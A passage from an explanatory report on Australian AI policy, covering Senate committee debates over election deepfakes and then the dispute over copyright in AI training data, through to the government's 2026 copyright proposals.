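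Shoebridge proposed a temporary ban on "unauthorised" AI-generated videos of candidates, from the formal start of the election until the day after the vote, with exemptions for parody, satire, fair criticism and news reporting. He presumably used "unauthorised" to mean that the candidate had not approved the video, because a ban only on material without an electoral authorisation would have left his own example legal.

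*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* went further, proposing a ban on all generative AI content in election material at the 2025 election, followed by mandatory codes. Pocock had already released AI-generated videos of the prime minister and opposition leader to show how easy they were to make, as he described in *Time running out to protect our democracy from lies and AI*. His ban would have been simpler to apply than Shoebridge's, since nobody would have had to decide whether a video was deceptive. But it would also have prohibited harmless uses, such as an AI-generated picture on a candidate's leaflet.

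### The American election

The Australian Senate committee extended its inquiry partly to observe the November 2024 election in the United States. In its final report, the committee found that AI appeared not to have significantly affected the course or outcome of that election. There were relatively few reports of deepfakes, and some of the more notable incidents, including fake videos of ballot fraud and hoax bomb threats to polling places, did not involve AI-generated content.

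*Don't Panic Yet*, a research paper on the 2024 elections, likewise argued that traditional influences had mattered more than generative AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute were more worried because they found that AI-generated content had amplified conspiracy theories and other harmful narratives, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024). Both findings can be true, because a fake can spread a harmful idea without changing an election's result.

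The American evidence weakened the case for an emergency ban, but it did little to support the Tech Accord, which covered only AI-generated deception. Neither the ban nor the accord would have stopped a fake staged with actors. The committee re-endorsed its interim recommendations and stressed that social media platforms should be "held accountable for the content that they publish". This is consistent with the evidence of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, who had told the committee that deepfakes do most of their harm when platforms show them to millions of people.

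Sheldon, the committee's chair, told Muscat that the government's disinformation legislation would hold platforms accountable (*Parliamentary inquiry chair says digital platforms need to be accountable for disinformation*, 2024).

### What happened next

That legislation, the misinformation bill, failed within weeks, at the end of 2024. It would have imposed new duties on platforms and given ACMA enforcement powers, including over AI-generated political material. DIGI gave evidence on the bill to a separate Senate inquiry. UTS (2025), the Sydney university whose researchers had helped DIGI prepare the original code, said the bill's failure left DIGI's code as the only instrument governing misinformation and disinformation in Australia.

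The main question in DIGI's 2025 review was whether the code should drop misinformation and cover only disinformation. An earlier UTS article (2025) explained that people spread misinformation innocently and disinformation with intent. ACMA had asked for the code to cover both when DIGI was developing it.

The distinction could matter a great deal for deepfakes. A campaigner who makes a fake video of a candidate is spreading disinformation, but thousands of people who believe the video may then share it in good faith. Under a narrower code, a platform might have no commitment to act on their posts, even though they could reach more voters than the original. The UTS researchers argued that platforms have a responsibility to act on misinformation. Notley, Park and colleagues (2025), who study media literacy, also strongly opposed the change in their *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice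 on Disinformation and Misinformation*. The best argument for the change is probably the one the Coalition made against the bill, that people honestly disagree about what is false and no one should police their mistakes. But a company can label a fake video without accusing everyone who shared it of lying.

The Tech Accord's results were also disappointing. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the 27 signatories had reported in reply to a US senator, on the accord's website and in answer to the Center's own questions. About 85% gave the senator some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two channels. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Google, Microsoft and TikTok, all DIGI members, were among the six companies that used all three. X, another member, told the senator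 that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not say what they did about it.

These figures measure what companies reported, not what they did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers accepted the companies' claims in good faith, and that almost two-thirds of the "not met" ratings were given because a company had submitted no report. Some of those companies may have kept their promises, but the accord gave outsiders no way to check. ACMA had much the same problem with DIGI's code.

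Australia voted in May 2025 without a ban on election deepfakes. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of federal agencies, later assessed that AI had not interfered with the running of the election and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results. The Australian Government's summary of that assessment did not address whether deepfakes had misled voters about candidates. DIGI's *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) reported that its members had introduced new labels and safeguards for AI-generated content, especially during elections. It is hard to know how much these measures helped, since the American election had also passed without serious disruption by AI.

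The government never fully implemented the committee's compromise. In November 2024, *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) complained that the government had acted on neither the voluntary codes nor the review. The closest thing to a labelling code in the government's 2026 response is a guide for businesses on being clear about AI-generated content. The guide came out in December 2025, seven months after the election the committee had wanted the codes for.

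In Part 7 of its response, which deals with elections, the government cited a bill it had introduced in 2024 that would have prohibited people from authorising inaccurate and misleading electoral communications. The bill would also have required a notice on material modified with AI or other digital technology, but Parliament did not pass it before the 2025 election. An official could have enforced the notice requirement by checking whether someone had altered a video, without deciding whether its political message was true. The requirement would have met part of Rogers' objection, though a foreign government making deepfakes would have been very unlikely to obey it.

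The government promised no replacement but said it would consider changes to electoral law after a parliamentary committee finished its inquiry into the 2025 election. In the meantime it emphasised public education, including a planned National Media Literacy Strategy and the AEC's "Stop and Consider" campaign, which encourages voters to check their sources. The Senate committee had asked for binding rules in time for the election of the 49th Parliament, a deadline the government could still meet when it tabled its response, dated March 2026.

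## Copyright and the data used to train AI

### Why training raises a copyright question

To train a large language model, a developer gathers a vast amount of text, much of it scraped from the web (copied automatically by software). The developer runs this text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. The finished model does not normally hold a readable copy of every book it was trained on, but the developer has to copy the books to train it.

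Australia's Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work. It also allows fair copying without permission for certain purposes, including research or study, criticism or review, and parody or satire. The committee called these exceptions "fair use", but in Australia they are usually called "fair dealing". American fair use is open-ended, so a US court can apply it to a purpose that no statute mentions, such as training AI. An Australian developer must first show that its copying falls within one of the listed purposes.

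The Australian Copyright Council told the committee that scraping was unlikely to qualify. It doubted that an Australian court would find it fair to copy works without payment to build a technology that effectively competes with them. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Australia's Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining*, Australian law has no specific exception for AI training and no scheme for paying copyright owners when developers train on their works.

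Where a model is trained also matters, because Australian copyright law mainly governs copying done in Australia. Suppose a company in Melbourne and a company in California each train a commercial model on the same Australian novel without permission. The Melbourne company has probably infringed copyright. The Californian company can argue fair use in an American court and, if it wins, sell its model to Australians. A cautious developer would therefore buy licences or train abroad.

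### DIGI's position

The Australian Senate committee did not cite DIGI in its final report's discussion of copyright. DIGI may have raised the subject in Submission 155, but the committee's reports do not show what view, if any, it took.

APRA AMCOS's *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology Interim Report Response* (2025), a submission by the body that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, lists DIGI among the groups that the Productivity Commission met during its later inquiry into data and digital technology. This shows that DIGI took part, but not what position it took.

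The views of DIGI's members are not a reliable guide to DIGI's own position. Google and Meta train large models, but Spotify, another founding member in 2024, depends on licensed music. Limelight's *Australian Government rules out text and data mining (TDM) exception* named the Tech Council of Australia and the Business Council of Australia as the industry groups that had sought looser rules.

### The case for freer use

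Lucinda Longcroft of Google conceded to the committee that her company trained AI on copyrighted works without permission or payment. She said that copyright in most countries lasts at least 70 years after an author's death, so a model trained only on older works would have little information about modern events or LGBTQI rights and would probably be biased. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services argued similarly about Australian culture, saying that the availability of content was key to representing "non-dominant cultures" in AI.

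These are good reasons to include recent Australian works in the training data, but they don't justify using those works without payment, because a model can learn as much from a licensed novel as from an unlicensed one. When the committee asked Amazon whether its concern for Australian culture included paying Australian creators, the company declined to answer.

The Schools and TAFE Copyright Advisory Group, which represents schools and vocational colleges on copyright, made a better argument, which was that American developers could rely on fair use while Australian ones could not. It asked for reforms "to level the playing field". In the example above, the Melbourne company bears a cost that its Californian competitor may avoid, and the novelist may get nothing from the Californian company anyway.

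The Australian Digital Alliance, which campaigns for copyright reform, stressed that AI development in Australia was uncertain because training data might include text, artworks, photographs and music still under copyright. It made this point in its *Submission in response to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, on the government's 2023 discussion paper. In its submission to the Senate inquiry, it discussed the same conflict between promoting AI and protecting copyright. The uncertainty probably hurts small developers most, since large ones can afford to be sued.

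### The case for permission and payment

The Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for authors and publishers, welcomed AI in principle and wanted its members to license work to Australian developers. It told the committee that developers could already use a vast range of content lawfully, including under "efficient and fair licensing arrangements". It also disputed the idea that Australia was falling behind other countries. Britain had recently refused to broaden its copyright exception, Japan was considering narrowing its own, and American developers faced more than 24 copyright cases.

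Creators also worried about their incomes. The Australian Society of Authors expected a flood of cheap AI-generated books to push down the price of books written by people. APRA AMCOS warned that streaming services might prefer deepfake music because they would pay no royalties on it. In surveys by creators' own organisations, 94% of responding members of the Australian Writers' Guild expected AI to harm their livelihoods, and 82% of music creators said AI might leave them unable to make a living from their work.

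These figures measure how worried people are, and they come from organisations campaigning on the issue. A Creative Australia survey found that 43% of composers and 29% of writers thought AI would increase their own opportunities to earn. Still, someone who expects to gain from using AI may also want to be paid when their work is used to train it.

The Writers' Guild and other screen organisations wanted developers to get permission and pay before training on a work, and then to pay royalties when they or their customers made money from the output. The organisations argued that a model can write a successful screenplay only because it has learned from successful screenplays written by people.

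The Australian Association of Voice Actors said companies were feeding actors' recordings into AI systems to clone their voices without consent. Copyright may protect a recording, but it does not protect the voice itself, and the actor may not own the recording. Paying copyright owners for training data could therefore still leave actors unpaid and without control over how their voices are used.

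### What the disagreement turns on

Creators seem to be right that current Australian law requires a licence for training, at least when the copying is done in Australia. It is harder to say whether the law should require one. A developer might argue that its model does something similar to a person who reads a thousand novels from a library and then writes another without paying the authors again. But a person cannot produce novels for millions of customers at once, which is why the Copyright Council gave so much weight to competition. American law doesn't settle the matter. In June 2025, one federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

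The next dispute is whether licensing can work at this scale. Meta told the committee that documenting individual items of training data was "infeasible", and that it was impossible to know for certain whether particular public data was under copyright. That is believable for billions of web pages, many by people who don't belong to a collecting society. It is less convincing for books, recorded music and newspapers, whose copyright owners are usually easy to find and already sell licences. A licensing system could start with those works, though it would leave out most people who write online.

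Developers also say that strict rules only send training overseas. Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, cited technology companies' investment of billions of dollars in Australia as evidence that copyright was no barrier. The Australian Government reported that Australia had the world's second-highest investment in data centres in 2024, at US$6.7 billion, despite having no copyright exception for AI training. This weakens the claim that copyright keeps data centres away, but the figure is little evidence of where training happens, because companies can use a data centre to run models they trained elsewhere.

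### Questions the companies would not answer

The committee asked Amazon, Google and Meta how they collected training data. All three said they used publicly available information and pointed to robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to ask automated programs not to access their sites. The file is more useful to website owners than to authors. A novelist cannot edit the file on a site that hosts a pirated copy of her book, and changing the file now would not remove the book from a model already trained on it.

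The senators also wanted to know about the personal data these companies hold from their other services. They got some answers, but each company left important questions open:

- **Amazon:** Matt Levey confirmed that the company used a "limited number" of recordings from its Alexa home devices to improve the service. He promised to supply the proportion later, and Amazon never did.
- **Google:** The committee listed 28 Google products and services and asked which had supplied user data for AI training. Google replied that it trained on publicly available data and referred to its privacy policy. It had been clearer at the hearing about Google Cloud and Workspace, whose customers must give permission first.
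- **Meta:** The company confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. It did not say whether it also used private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp.

Google's Tulsee Doshi said one reason for withholding details of training data was to protect intellectual property that helps companies compete. The committee called this hypocrisy because Google was invoking its own intellectual property to avoid disclosing its use of other people's. A company's methods for selecting and filtering data can be a legitimate trade secret, but that would not prevent it from publishing a summary of its sources.

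The committee cited independent evidence of the same problem from Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index. In May 2024, the index scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini at 47 and Amazon's Titan at 41. Across all the models, developers were most secretive about data, including whether it contained copyrighted or personal material.

None of these criticisms named DIGI.

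### Recommendations 8 to 10

The committee sided with the creators. It described as "farcical" the suggestion that taking Australian content served the greater good by getting Australian culture into AI, and said the companies should begin by licensing the work fairly. It then made three recommendations:

- **Recommendation 8:** The government should keep consulting creators through the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group, a forum run by the Attorney-General's Department, about the "unprecedented theft of their work by multinational tech companies".
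- **Recommendation 9:** It should require AI developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training data, and to license and pay for those works.
- **Recommendation 10:** It should urgently consult the creative industry on how to pay creators for commercial AI outputs based on their work.

The word "theft" was stronger than the committee's own legal analysis supported. The committee said that unlicensed training was "likely" to breach Australian law, but also that if the taking of creative works "is not already unlawful, then it should be". It did not analyse how the law applies when a company makes the copies in another country, which is the main legal obstacle to a claim in Australia.

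Recommendation 9 would do the most for creators. Many cannot sue because they cannot find out whether a developer used their work. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, the union for creative and media workers, asked for public summaries of training data for that reason. Parliament could make disclosure a condition of selling a model in Australia, wherever it was trained. The committee did not say whether it intended this, and without that condition the rule might apply mainly to local developers.

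Recommendation 10 would be harder to put into practice. A model's answer may draw on patterns from millions of works, and usually nobody can say how much any one author contributed. A levy shared among creators would avoid this problem but would pay people whose work made no difference to the answer. The committee sensibly asked for consultation instead of choosing a way to pay creators.

The committee was less careful in describing those who wanted a copyright exemption for AI training. It wrote that they mostly represented AI developers and production companies, but the only submitter it cited as asking for changes to the law was the group representing schools and vocational colleges.

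The Copyright Agency (2024) welcomed the report the day after its release and repeated its language about "unprecedented theft".

### The text and data mining exception

Developers mainly hoped for a text and data mining exception, a copyright rule that would let them copy works for analysis or training without permission. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission's interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology* raised the idea for discussion. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* lists the report's three options: leave the law unchanged, make licensing easier (for example through collecting societies), or add text and data mining to the purposes covered by fair dealing.

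Submitters disagreed about whether the Commission favoured the last of these. The Copyright Agency's *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025) pointed out that the Commission's interim report made no recommendation on copyright and only asked for comment. According to the *Supplementary Submission to PC* (2025) from the Writers' Guild (AWG) and its collecting society (AWGACS), Commission staff told them the same thing at a meeting, but accepted that the Commission's history of supporting fair use might have given another impression. The two bodies still thought the interim report endorsed an exception in substance.

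The Copyright Agency's *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) argued that Australia needed no copyright exception to develop AI or host data centres, and that multinational companies were the main ones asking for one. In *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Law Council of Australia, which had less money at stake, also considered major copyright reform unlikely to be necessary.

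The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception on 26 October 2025. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she described it as letting developers use Australian work "for free and without permission". That accurately describes a broad exception, but the Commission's option was narrower, because a developer relying on fair dealing would still have had to show that its copying was fair. iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws* reported that she told the technology and creative industries to find "sensible and workable solutions" together.

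### The government's response and the 2026 proposals

Part 5 of the Australian Government's 2026 response covers Recommendations 8, 9 and 10, along with one recommendation each from the Greens and Senator Pocock. The government repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception. It was considering the reference group's replies to a consultation on licensing arrangements, how copyright applies to material made with AI, and cheaper ways to enforce small claims.

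This amounted to accepting Recommendation 8, though the government did not use the word "theft". It did not commit to the disclosure rule in Recommendation 9 or mention payment for AI outputs, the subject of Recommendation 10. It said only that future consultations might cover other copyright issues. A small claims forum would help a photographer who knows that a company copied her pictures, but it would not give photographers a new way to find out whether theirs had been copied.

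Pressure for change continued after Rowland's decision. In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reported that AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars' worth of data centres in return for a copyright carve-out, and that the governing Labor Party was split. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to side with creators. He said in a speech that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", including control over the price, and called anything less theft (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives from AI*, 2026). But copyright reform remained unresolved, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's note on the speech, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026).

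In September, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) revealed that the government was considering ways to allow training on local content. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), writing to Albanese on 2 November, understood that the options included:

- a statutory licence, under which the law permits the use in return for payment and the owner cannot refuse;
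- extended collective licensing, under which a collecting society can license works by people who are not its members, usually unless they opt out;
- licensing quotas, which would apparently require developers to make a set number of deals.

All 23 members of a British coalition of creators' groups also objected, signing a letter against any opt-out system, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

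Some opponents said the proposals amounted to a text and data mining exception. That overstates what a statutory licence would do, since owners would be paid, and Australian schools have long copied material under one. But a statutory licence is hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise that artists would control the price of their work. Its effect on copyright owners would depend largely on the rate. A low rate could leave a successful novelist worse off than under the present law, while giving an obscure blogger her first payment from an AI company.

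A former chair of Australia's competition regulator urged the government to reconsider the proposed AI copyright reforms, according to *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (Australasian Lawyer, 18 November 2026). He preferred negotiated licences or a court decision, and warned of a constitutional challenge. The challenge would presumably rely on the rule that the Commonwealth must provide "just terms" when it acquires property.

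The Digital Creators Coalition said in early November that the government had released no draft legislation. Until Parliament changes the law, a company that trains a commercial model in Australia on copyrighted books needs the owners' permission or a convincing argument that the training falls under an existing exception.
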